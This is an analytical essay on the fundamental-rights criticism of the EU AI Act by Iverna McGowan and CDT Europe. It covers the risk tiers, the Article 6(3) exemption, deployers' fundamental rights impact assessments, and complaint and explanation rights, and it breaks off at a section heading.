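# Iverna McGowan on fundamental-rights safeguards in the EU AI Act

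## McGowan and the criticism of the Commission's 2021 draft

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few AI practices, and its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives a welfare benefit. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. For most of that period, Iverna McGowan, an Irish human rights advocate, directed the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT Europe), a digital rights non-profit. Her office welcomed the proposal but argued that it poorly protected the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the EU Charter), which include privacy, equal treatment and an effective remedy before a court.

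McGowan came to technology from human rights campaigning. She spent seven years at Amnesty International's Brussels office as executive director and advocacy director, and in 2016 she accepted a civil rights prize on her team's behalf for its litigation under the EU's Race Equality Directive, according to the OECD's speaker page *Iverna McGowan*. She then advised the UN Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (UN Human Rights) on online civic space and the rule of law. She joined CDT Europe in October 2020 and returned to UN Human Rights in 2024 as its technology and human rights adviser. CPDP's *Iverna McGowan*, a biography from a Brussels privacy conference, credits her with founding the CDT office, but the legal entity slightly predates her tenure. In *What's Next for Human Rights, Privacy and Data Protection in Europe?* (2020), she told Petra Arts of the internet company Cloudflare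 that the office had become a Belgian non-profit the year before and was still setting up its operations.

### Who wrote what

The texts relevant to McGowan's position have different authors, and some are stronger evidence of what she thought than others.

- McGowan speaks for herself in UNRIC's *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, an interview with the UN's information centre for Western Europe. She gave it as a UN Human Rights adviser, after leaving CDT Europe. It deals with AI and human rights in general and touches on the AI Act only in passing.
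- In March 2024 she co-wrote an overview of the final text with Laura Lazaro Cabrera, a lawyer at CDT Europe: Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan (2024), in *A Series on the EU AI Act*. Most of it explains the law, with criticism along the way.
- CDT Europe issued several texts under her direction that name no author. In May 2021 CDT Europe answered a consultation by the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation that was preparing its own AI treaty. A policing brief followed, CDT Europe's *The Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition AI Tech in Policing* (2023). The office also sent the Commission a submission on the draft's "ethical and legal requirements", to which both the brief and the 2024 paper link.
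- A newsletter from June 2023 names two of her staff as co-authors: Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*.
- On 30 November 2021 a coalition of 114 organisations issued a joint statement, which appears in Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* and in a declaration from Amnesty International (2021). A coalition text shows what its members could agree on. It cannot stand in for McGowan's view.
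- The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law thanked McGowan for feedback on a paper about the draft, ECNL (2021). People give feedback on papers they disagree with, so the thanks are no sign that she endorsed it.

### How the draft worked

The Commission sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. It proposed to ban a few practices at the top level, such as live facial recognition by police in public places, though with exceptions. Companies could sell high-risk systems, the second level, only after meeting a set of requirements. For a third group, including chatbots, people would have to be told that they were dealing with a machine. The draft put no mandatory requirements on the rest, and according to Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), most existing AI systems fell outside its requirements.

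A system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be part of a product that already needed a safety check under EU safety law, such as a medical device. Or its intended use could be listed in Annex III, which had eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice.

If a company develops software to rank job applicants and sells it to a supermarket chain, the company is the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the draft, the provider had to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It then needed a conformity assessment, a check that the system met these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider did this check itself,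 though biometric identification could require an outside examiner, called a "notified body". The provider then signed a declaration, entered the system in a public register and could start selling it. The supermarket chain, which the draft called the "user" and the final Act calls the deployer, had to follow the instructions and monitor the system. The job applicant, the affected person, had no role in any of these steps.

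The Commission took the Act's structure from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product safety, which also covers toys and lifts. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) records that this structure survived the whole legislative process, and Kaminski and Selbst (2025) describe the framework as the core of the Act. The lawyer Lilian Edwards gave part of the reason for the choice in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022): EU constitutional and internal-market law constrained what the Commission could write, and it understandably used a system that already existed.

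In its 2023 brief, CDT Europe objected that the requirements fell mainly on providers, with "very minimal obligations" on deployers and almost no fundamental rights assessment. It also worried about the technical standards behind the outside examinations, because public-interest groups struggle to get into the bodies that write them. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, had made a similar complaint in its first reaction, *EU's AI proposal must go further to prevent surveillance and discrimination*, which called the reliance on developers naive.

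### From proposal to application

The Commission published its draft on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. In *Defining the Future*, Kalpakos (2023) dates the final negotiating session to 6 December 2023. The governments' representatives endorsed the resulting text on 2 February 2024, two parliamentary committees followed on 13 February, and the full Parliament approved it on 13 March. The Council approved it in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

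The Act's duties were to apply in stages after it entered into force. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, while the duties for Annex III systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the Annex III duties through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have tied their start to the readiness of standards and other support. Parliament and Council agreed in May 2026 to set fixed dates instead, as the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 for many Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

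Under the agreed text, the main high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone in December 2026, so much of the argument about whether the Act protects rights is still about its future effects.

### Can a list capture risk?

CDT Europe criticised the draft in its 2021 consultation response, writing that any application of AI can be high-risk, depending on what it is used for. For example, a music-streaming app that recommends songs looks harmless, but it becomes high-risk if it starts to analyse a listener's speech for emotional state or gender. CDT Europe also wanted the risk assessment to consider whether people have a choice, since someone who needs a job can hardly refuse an employer's recruitment software.

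McGowan made a similar point to UNRIC, saying that generative AI's implications for human rights depend on the kind of tool, the sector using it and the context, such as the strength of the rule of law in a given country. She was not discussing the Act's tiers, so the remark supports the general claim about risk but does not show what she would have replaced the list with.

The claim is hard to dispute, but it is a weaker criticism of the draft than it might seem, because Annex III is largely a list of uses. CIPL (2021), a policy centre that works with industry on data regulation, praised the Commission for regulating high-risk use cases rather than the technology itself or whole sectors. But the draft missed differences in context within the same category of use. For example, two benefits agencies may run the same fraud-detection model, one with caseworkers who reopen doubtful cases and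 one that cuts payments automatically. Both uses fall under one heading of Annex III, even though the danger to a claimant is very different.

The critics' second claim was that legislators cannot settle the level of risk in advance. The coalition statement from Amnesty International made this argument and added that the draft let the Commission update the list of high-risk systems, but not the bans or the list of systems with disclosure duties. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, raised a different problem in 2021, that AI-generated fake content could wear down trust in scientific information without directly harming any individual. A test based on harm to individuals will tend to miss such damage.

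The Commission could partly address this by adding uses to Annex III as they emerged, though only under the existing eight headings. But somebody has to notice the harm first, and here CDT Europe's proposals were more useful than the general complaint. It wanted at-risk groups to help decide which uses counted as risky. It also wanted human rights impact assessments after a system had gone into use, since a risk category rests on a prediction that needs checking.

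CDT Europe also objected to the way the Act's risk categories fit together. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan repeat the criticism from the office's earlier submission to the Commission that the categorisation of risk is unclear, "at times oscillating between context, technology and human rights". They add that the Act contains no single definition of high risk. Their summary of the final bans shows the problem, since some bans depend on a system's effects, such as significant harm, while others depend on its function, whatever the consequences.

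A law can reasonably use mixed criteria, as criminal codes do when they punish some acts for their results and others regardless of result. Mixed criteria become a problem when two practices with the same effect on a person land in different tiers, and facial recognition is the critics' strongest example. The draft banned police from scanning faces live in public places, with exceptions, but did not ban them from recording a crowd and identifying everyone later. CDT Europe called the distinction arbitrary because police can use either method to compile a list of everyone at a protest. The Commission argued in recital 18 of the draft that live identification has immediate consequences and leaves little opportunity for checks. That is a fair reason to treat a wrongful arrest on the spot as especially serious, but it does not address the effect on a protester whom the police correctly identify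 later.

The third part of the criticism concerns standing, or whether the law lets a person take action. Product-safety law mainly governs relations between manufacturers and public authorities. People injured by a faulty product usually turn to other law, such as liability law. The draft followed this pattern and gave affected people no right to complain or seek a remedy under the Act itself.

In 2021, CDT Europe called the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, essential but not fully equipped for collective algorithmic harm, in part because it relies on individual consent that people often give without understanding the consequences. CDT Europe was responding to a version of the argument that the AI Act did not need to repeat rights people already had under the GDPR and EU equality laws. The response is persuasive on that point, but it does not show that product-safety law and individual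 rights are incompatible. Parliament later proposed rights to an explanation and to complain while keeping the product-safety structure, so omitting them was the drafters' choice rather than a necessary result of the model.

### Risk-based or rights-based?

Many governments and companies liked the risk tiers for two respectable reasons, proportionality and legal certainty. One government told the Council of the EU in written comments on the draft that the level of obligation should follow the level of possible harm. On this view, a spam filter should not face the same paperwork as a system that assesses asylum claims. CCIA (2021), a trade association for technology companies, supported the risk-based approach on the day of the proposal while asking the Commission to avoid "unnecessary red tape". Companies also need to know which rules apply before they sell a product, and a rule that depends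 on context would not tell them.

Some rights groups rejected the risk-based approach. In a comment on Parliament's text, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe called it the most fundamental shortcoming because it left systems that were neither banned nor high-risk basically unregulated. ECNL wanted minimum transparency and human rights safeguards for every AI system.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) make a legal point in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that makes the objection more serious. They thought that different rules for different levels of risk made sense, but doubted that the draft set only a minimum standard on which member states could build. If it went further, placing a system in a low tier could leave it without EU rules and also prevent national parliaments from regulating it. They warned that the Act might deregulate more than it regulated.

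CDT Europe stood between these camps. In its 2021 response, it accepted that a risk-based approach helps to identify the applications that need further regulation, but asked for a more nuanced analysis of risk and recommended combining risk assessments with human rights impact assessments. Its criticism of the draft used the phrase "rights-based approach", but it was not asking to scrap the tiers. This position is more defensible than outright rejection because it keeps the proportionality of the tiers and adds a second check, closer to the actual use, where the tiers are crude.

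Others have criticized the Act from nearly the opposite side, for not following risk closely enough. Yadav, in *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, finds gaps such as rigid categories and uneven standards of risk assessment. Yadav and the rights groups both object that a system's listed category is a poor measure of its danger, but their remedies can differ. Someone who cares mainly about accurate risk assessment will want to let harmless systems out of the high-risk class, while a rights advocate will ask who decides that a system is harmless and what happens to the affected person if that decision is wrong.

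### The Article 6 exemption

The 2021 draft automatically treated every system listed in Annex III as high-risk, but the final Act exempts some of them. According to Ceraulo and Reis, the Council added a filter in December 2022 under which a listed system would count as high-risk only if its output played a major role in the final decision and was not "purely accessory" to it.

The negotiators kept the idea and rewrote the test. Under what is now Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan set out the Act's four examples:

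- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them;
- it performs a preparatory task.

Regardless of all these, a system in an Annex III area is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or preferences.

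The provider decides whether the exemption applies. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan stress that it faces few obstacles, since it must document its reasoning but only has to give it to the authorities on request. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces most of the Act, can examine the system if it has sufficient reason to think that the provider misclassified it. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan do not mention that a provider using the exemption must also register the system. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* reports that the Digital Omnibus negotiators kept this duty, in simplified form, after the Commission had tried to remove it.

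There is a good case for some exemption. Without one, a program that converts application forms between file formats could face all the high-risk obligations just because a recruiter uses it. The profiling rule also prevents much of the obvious abuse, since many of the systems that worry rights groups are built to evaluate people. Because the duties have not yet started, no one knows how many providers will use the exemption or how often they will use it wrongly.

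The difficult cases are systems that fall just short of profiling. In a 2021 answer about how to define AI, CDT Europe described a system that extracts and organises information from CVs without ranking the candidates. It wanted the law to cover such systems because their errors and biases still reach the person who makes the decision. A provider could now plausibly call the same system a preparatory tool. If the software regularly loses foreign qualifications, a recruiter will reject qualified people without learning that the software caused it, and the provider will have documented that there was no significant risk.

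The exemption thus reflects what the critics had said from the beginning, that a heading in Annex III does not settle how dangerous a system is. But someone who thinks that risk depends on context would find it odd to leave the judgement to the provider, who often makes it before knowing which deployer will buy the system, how far the deployer's staff will rely on it, or whom it will affect.

Much now depends on how the Commission interprets the test. It published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026, according to Feedbagel's *CDT Europe AI Bulletin* (2026), a repost of CDT Europe's newsletter. CDT Europe, which McGowan had left two years earlier, asked for revisions. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that it wanted clearer interpretations of key provisions and warned that several of the Commission's examples could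 lead to inconsistent application of the Act.

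## Impact assessments by the organisations that use AI

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a written study that some deployers must complete before they first use a high-risk system. It describes whom the system will affect, how it could harm their rights and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. The 2021 draft had no similar requirement, and adding one partly addresses CDT Europe's complaint that deployers had hardly any duties.

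Three other assessments can apply to the same system. For example, a company that sells a city a tool for scoring benefit claims for fraud must, as provider, run a risk-management process under Article 9 of the Act. It must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them throughout the system's life. It must also complete the conformity assessment. Both assessments concern the product as sold.

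The third is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which is the city's responsibility under the GDPR. Article 35 requires one when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. These rights and freedoms include more than privacy, so a careful DPIA of the fraud tool would already discuss discrimination. But a DPIA starts from how data is handled, while a FRIA starts from how the system is used. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) adds that, in practice, DPIAs do not cover fundamental rights comprehensively.

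### Why deployers?

The case for putting a duty on deployers is that they have information providers usually lack. For instance, the company selling the fraud tool does not know that many of one city's claimants are recent migrants with gaps in their records, or that the city has only two caseworkers to review high scores.

The weakness of these assessments is that deployers often know little about how the system works, and a small town may employ nobody who could find out. Article 27, the Act's provision on FRIAs, requires the deployer to take the provider's information into account, so on technical questions the assessment will rarely be better than the provider's documentation. That is a good reason to keep the provider's duties as well, but the provider would still lack the facts about the city.

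The FRIA is quite different from what McGowan's office had proposed. In 2021, CDT Europe recommended to the Council of Europe that impact assessments be carried out after a system had gone into use, and that the results be studied for trends to improve later risk assessments. The office also wanted independent third parties to audit systems for discrimination, under national rules on what to look for and who could qualify as an auditor, and a legal requirement for consultation.

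In its answers, the office said that when a system acts on its own analysis, the law should hold responsible the people who selected or deployed it. That fits well with a deployer duty, but it concerns liability. The office did not say that deployers should write the assessments, so it would be a stretch to credit it with designing the FRIA.

### From Parliament's version to Article 27

The Commission's draft mentioned impact assessments only to say that users should draw on the provider's instructions when carrying out a data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already required. Parliament added a separate duty in June 2023. As Ceraulo and Reis summarised it, deployers would have to identify the people likely to be affected, assess the effect on EU Charter rights, particularly for marginalised or vulnerable communities, and draft a plan for mitigating the risks. The newsletter reports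 this duty as one of Parliament's changes, but CDT Europe's own demands at the end don't include it. They are mostly about complaints and police use of facial recognition.

The negotiators kept the idea and cut it down considerably.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Nobody | Deployers of Annex III systems, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private entities providing public services, and deployers using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance; same exception |
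| What they assess | Nothing | Foreseeable impact on fundamental rights, and whether the use complies with fundamental rights law | Specific risks of harm to the affected groups |
| Mitigation | None | A detailed plan to mitigate the harms | Measures to take if the risks materialise |
| If no plan is possible | No rule | The deployer must not start using the system | No rule |
| Consultation | None | Representatives of affected groups, with six weeks to respond; small firms exempt | None required |

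The final duty applies to Annex III systems only, so AI that is high-risk because it forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, falls outside it. The legal text, which RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, requires six elements:

- a description of the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
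- the period of time and the frequency of the intended use;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in the specific context;
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the provider's information;
- a description of how the deployer will implement human oversight, according to the instructions for use;
- the measures to take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

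The last element is much weaker than Parliament's mitigation plan. A city could write that its fraud tool may wrongly flag claimants with irregular incomes, and that anyone wrongly flagged can complain to a named office. That would cover both the risks and the response to them without making wrong flags less common. Other duties, including equality law, might require the city to do more, but Article 27 does not explicitly require it to reduce a risk before use begins.

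The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an existing assessment by the provider. This saves work when ten towns buy the same software, but it is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the deployer duty, because the provider's assessment will lack the local facts that the FRIA is supposed to add. The effect will depend largely on how strictly authorities interpret "similar cases".

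Article 27 requires deployers to update the information if they consider that any of the elements has changed. This is its closest requirement to the later assessments that CDT Europe wanted in 2021. A city that discovers a new group of affected people must revise its document, but the article does not require it to count, a year later, how many people the tool wrongly flagged.

After finishing the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results by sending a completed template. It may be excused from this if an authority has allowed the system into use without a conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

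### What happens after a bad result

Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan identified three gaps in March 2024. Nothing in the Act prevents a deployer from launching a system that performed poorly in the FRIA. The market surveillance authority does not have to approve the assessment before deployment, and it has no explicit power to halt deployment if the system "fails".

Article 27 supports their account of all three gaps. Their paper is less exact on timing. It places the FRIA before the system goes on the market, which is the provider's step, while Article 27 requires it before deployment. The third gap may be deeper than they suggest, because Article 27 sets no standard for passing a FRIA, and an authority would need one before it could stop a system for failing.

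Other powers partly fill this gap. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use of a high-risk system and tell the authority if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk in the sense of Article 79. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan explain that a system presents such a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. A FRIA that predicts serious harm would give the deployer written grounds for thinking so. But the deployer judges whether the threshold is met, and a duty to "suspend" use fits a system already in use better than one that isn't yet.

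The market surveillance authority can also investigate a system that presents a risk and order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it under Article 79. Article 82 lets the authority demand measures even when a high-risk system complies with the Act. An alarming FRIA could prompt either step. Article 83, which Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan also mention, is less helpful because it is directed at providers and formal faults, such as a missing conformity marking.

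So an authority can stop a system because it is dangerous, but not on the basis of the FRIA itself. The paper is therefore right to use the word "explicit". In practice, someone at the authority has to read the form and notice the problem, and Article 27 does not require anyone there to review it.

The most useful backstop may be in the GDPR rather than the AI Act. If a data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that the organisation cannot sufficiently reduce, Article 36 of the GDPR says the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing, and the authority can ban the processing. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves these duties intact. This comes fairly close to the check that Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan found missing, at least for systems that process personal data.

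Bodies that protect fundamental rights also have a role. In 2021 CDT Europe gave the example of equality bodies with a mandate to investigate discrimination by a government department in allocating social security. Article 77 gives such bodies access to documents made under the Act when they need them for their work. Under the 2026 amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they make their requests through the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body could read the city's FRIA this way, but it would need powers under other law to stop the system.

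Penalties are another weakness. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan write that breaches of deployers' duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Article 99(4), which sets those fines, lists deployers' duties under Article 26 but not the duty to carry out a FRIA under Article 27. The penalty for skipping a FRIA therefore depends largely on national rules. Member states also decide how far to fine public bodies, the main group that has to write FRIAs.

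A decent argument against requiring approval is that it would amount to a licensing system for public-sector software, with queues at authorities that many countries are still setting up. Deployers could also use an approved FRIA to deflect blame if something later went wrong. Parliament's rule avoided most of these problems by requiring no approval and instead barring deployers from putting a system into use if they could not produce a detailed mitigation plan. A determined deployer could nearly always have produced some plan, so the rule would have stopped fewer bad systems than its wording suggests. It would still have rightly placed the burden on deployers, and dropping it looks like a real loss.

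### A benefits agency and a supermarket

The duty works best in cases like the city's fraud tool. The city is a public body, and Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The provider probably could not use the Article 6 exemption, because scoring claimants for fraud normally involves profiling them.

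To complete the FRIA, the city would first describe where the score enters the process and whether the tool runs once, at application, or every month on all open claims. It would then list who is affected, which should include children and other people in claimants' households, because a stopped payment affects them too.

To assess the risks, the city would have to consider who is likely to be flagged wrongly. CDT Europe told the Council of Europe that such tools were frequently cutting and denying benefits, and that CDT's research had found particular harm to people with disabilities. The city would then explain which caseworker reviews a flag and what it will do if wrong flags accumulate, such as pausing the tool and repaying claimants.

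Suppose the city finds in a trial that the tool wrongly flags disabled claimants twice as often as others. It must report the risk, but Article 27 then allows it to go ahead. Equality law, the GDPR consultation or an intervention under Article 79 might still stop it. The assessment would at least be evidence that the city knew of the risk, which could matter a great deal to a claimant who later challenges a decision.

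Deployers must comply from 2 December 2027, and ECNL warns that the obligations will not cover systems already on the market by then unless someone substantially modifies them. The Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their older systems comply. A fraud tool that the city buys in 2026 could therefore run for years before the city has to assess it.

The supermarket chain that screens CVs must tell applicants that it is using the software, because filtering job applications is also an Annex III use. But it does not have to write a FRIA, because it is a private company that provides no public service, and recruitment is neither credit scoring nor insurance. If the city buys the same software to hire office clerks, it must write one, because for public bodies Article 27 covers every Annex III use except critical infrastructure.

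A rejected applicant will find this distinction hard to understand. It has some legal basis, since the EU Charter is addressed primarily to public authorities, but the legislators applied that principle inconsistently by including private banks and insurers. Presumably they thought that losing access to credit or health insurance was serious enough to justify requiring an assessment. Losing access to work is surely comparable, particularly in a town with one large employer. The exclusion of private employers seems to reflect bargaining more than a judgement about risk.

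A private hospital or school that provides a public service is arguably covered when it uses AI to screen CVs, since the article specifies the kind of organisation but does not require it to use the system for the public service itself.

### Does the FRIA duplicate other duties?

The usual objection is that the FRIA repeats work. A city that has completed a DPIA has already described the processing, the people affected, the risks and the safeguards. A second document on the same software takes staff time away from work such as checking the software. ECNL reports that, during the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, some industry actors proposed abolishing the requirement, and that there was also a risk that DPIAs would effectively replace it.

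Parliament and Council kept the FRIA but changed how it relates to the DPIA. Under the earlier wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces, the FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA that already met one of the FRIA's obligations. The amended article lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them in. ECNL, a critic of most of the Omnibus, had recommended this approach. The change addresses the complaint that deployers had to write the same paragraph twice, but they must still assess effects that the DPIA did not cover.

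For the fraud tool, a good DPIA would probably leave an FRIA little to add. The case for a separate FRIA therefore depends on what organisations do in practice. CDT Europe's 2021 answers cite a December 2020 report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which interviewed 100 officials and experts. The Agency found that, despite the GDPR, many organisations did not understand how to use data governance to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and that the problem was worst in the private sector.

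This is decent evidence that the DPIA alone was not working. It is weaker evidence that a FRIA will work, because staff who do not know how to look for discrimination will not learn how from a second form. The finding about the private sector also counts somewhat against the final text, which does not require a FRIA from most private deployers. The Omnibus now requires providers and deployers only to support their staff's AI literacy, not to ensure a sufficient level of it, and ECNL expects that this could lower the quality of FRIAs.

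### The official template

Article 27 contains little about method, so a lot depends on the questionnaire template that Article 27(5) requires from the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the Agency for Fundamental Rights. An accompanying notice explains who must carry out an assessment and when, and how this duty relates to the provider's obligations. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans a version that they can fill in online.

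Legal scholars had started on the same problem earlier. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out key elements for a model template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an unofficial advice note for EU-funded researchers, first covers planning, scoping and identifying risks, then analysing and managing them. It also has a section on participation, which the final Article 27 does not require.

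The official draft questionnaire follows the structure of Article 27(1). The AI Office can use it to ask pointed questions, such as how likely each harm is or whether the deployer spoke to any claimants, but it cannot restore Parliament's ban on starting to use a system without a mitigation plan. The office has invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. These trials should give some early evidence of whether a FRIA reveals problems that a DPIA missed.

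## Complaints, explanations and remedies for affected people

Suppose that a disabled woman applies for housing benefit and the city's fraud tool gives her claim a high score. A caseworker sees the score, agrees with it and refuses the claim. For her, "redress" could mean four things:

- an explanation from the city of the part the score played;
- a complaint to a public authority that can investigate the tool;
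- a court remedy against that authority if it ignores her or gets the answer wrong;
- compensation for what the refusal cost her.

None of the four gives her the benefit. To get it, she must have the refusal overturned, normally by appealing under national administrative law, which the AI Act does not change.

Article 47 of the EU Charter gives anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated the right to an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal, with a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time. A complaint to a regulator therefore does not satisfy Article 47 if no court can review the matter. People who cannot afford a lawyer must get legal aid if they need it for effective access to justice. Article 47 does not require every EU law to contain its own remedies, because national courts can provide them as long as those remedies work in practice. The Charter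 binds member states only when they implement EU law. Housing benefit is usually a national matter, but the city's use of the tool falls under the GDPR and will eventually fall under the AI Act too.

### What CDT Europe asked for

In its 2021 answers to the Council of Europe, CDT Europe said the current problem with automated decisions on jobs, benefits and education was the lack of effective remedies. It wanted some mandatory transparency about the use of AI and stronger duties to explain how a decision was reached, so that victims of discrimination would have a remedy "in practice". It noted that people harmed by police AI often cannot challenge it because the algorithms are proprietary or classified.

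Its proposal on liability was less convincing. Where a system supports a human decision, the office wanted the people making the decision to be responsible for any rights violation. In the benefit case, that could mean the caseworker, who may have had no way to check the score. Holding the city responsible would be fairer, and the city can afford to pay.

In the office's June 2023 bulletin, Ceraulo and Reis made a more specific demand. They urged the Council to accept Parliament's position, under which people could complain to a national authority if an AI system infringed their rights, with penalties for the harm. They wrote that the Commission's draft had omitted a right to a remedy for harm caused by AI, and that Parliament and the Council had since partly addressed this. The bulletin credits the two under "Also authored by", which implies a separate lead author, but there is no firm evidence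 that this was McGowan, so the demand is best treated as her office's position.

The final Act sets penalties only for breaches of its duties. If a system meets every requirement but still harms someone, there is no fine, and any fines that are imposed do not go to the person harmed.

### What became of Parliament's proposals

Parliament had largely copied its complaint procedure from the GDPR, but the negotiators removed most of the provisions that would have given a complainant leverage over the authority.

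| | Parliament, June 2023 | Final AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Role of the AI system, main parameters of the decision and related input data | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | Meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions |
| Complaint | About a system relating to the complainant; authority must report progress and outcome | By anyone; no duty to reply | About the complainant's own data; authority must report progress and outcome |
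| Court remedy against the authority | Yes, including when it fails to act on a complaint | None in the Act | Yes, including when it fails to act on a complaint |
| Compensation | No separate right | No separate right | Yes, for damage caused by a breach |

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. Complainants need not have been affected themselves, so in this respect the final text is wider than Parliament's version. The provision closely follows the Council's December 2022 proposal.

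The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) point out in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* that it doesn't have to investigate or even respond. The Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights group, adds that leaving the procedure to member states could make protection uneven, and calls the provisions in Italy's draft AI law "embryonic and vague".

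Product-safety law normally treats complaints as tips about dangerous products and leaves injured people to sue the manufacturer. That works less well for a benefit claimant, who has no comparable claim against the developer of a scoring tool.

The 2026 amendments slightly strengthened the complaints process for systems that the AI Office supervises itself, such as those built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer. According to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, the Office may use its investigative powers after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation, but it still has no duty to do so.

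Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

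Parliament would also have covered harm to socioeconomic well-being. Dropping this probably matters little for benefit claims, since a refusal can still affect fundamental rights. The loss of the related input data looks more serious, because a claimant could recognise and correct a wrong income figure. She can still get her own personal data under the GDPR, but that takes a second request.

It is also somewhat unclear how much the AI must have contributed. Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" its output, but the accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. A city could argue that a refusal was based mainly on its caseworker's judgment. Recitals help interpret an article but cannot override it, so that argument should fail where the score was a real basis for the refusal.

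The right also does not apply where EU law already provides the same explanation. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, Article 86 therefore "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. Article 86 should add the most when a human makes the final decision with real help from AI, because the GDPR's equivalent right mainly concerns fully automated decisions.

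Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, but the right to an explanation will probably be of little use until the Annex III rules start in December 2027, or perhaps later for older systems.

### Can an organisation act for her?

Few people refused a benefit will have the time or knowledge to pursue a complaint about software. EDRi's *Ensure rights and redress for people impacted by AI systems* proposed amendments in 2022 to deal with this. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Disability Forum helped draft it, but CDT Europe did not. It called for public interest organisations to be able to represent affected people and to complain on their own account. It also called for a right not to be subject to systems that break the Act, and for court remedies against both the authority and the user of the system.

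Organisations gained the ability to complain, because Article 85 is open to legal persons. A disability group could collect twenty similar refusals and send them to the authority together, which would be much better evidence of a fault than a single refusal. But the Act gives the group no general right to represent the claimants, and the group has no more right to an answer than they would if they complained themselves.

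Article 110 adds the AI Act to the Representative Actions Directive, which lets approved bodies sue on behalf of consumers. This could help people whom a bank's credit-scoring system has treated unlawfully. It is unlikely to help the benefit claimant, because the directive covers infringements by traders, and a city deciding on welfare is not normally acting as one. The GDPR is more useful to her because she can ask a non-profit to bring her data protection complaint, and member states may let such bodies act without being asked.

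Even where collective actions are available, they may miss people who do not know they belong to the affected group. The legal blog Transformative Private Law makes this point about opt-in compensation schemes, which people will not join if they think they were simply unlucky.

### Following the refused claim

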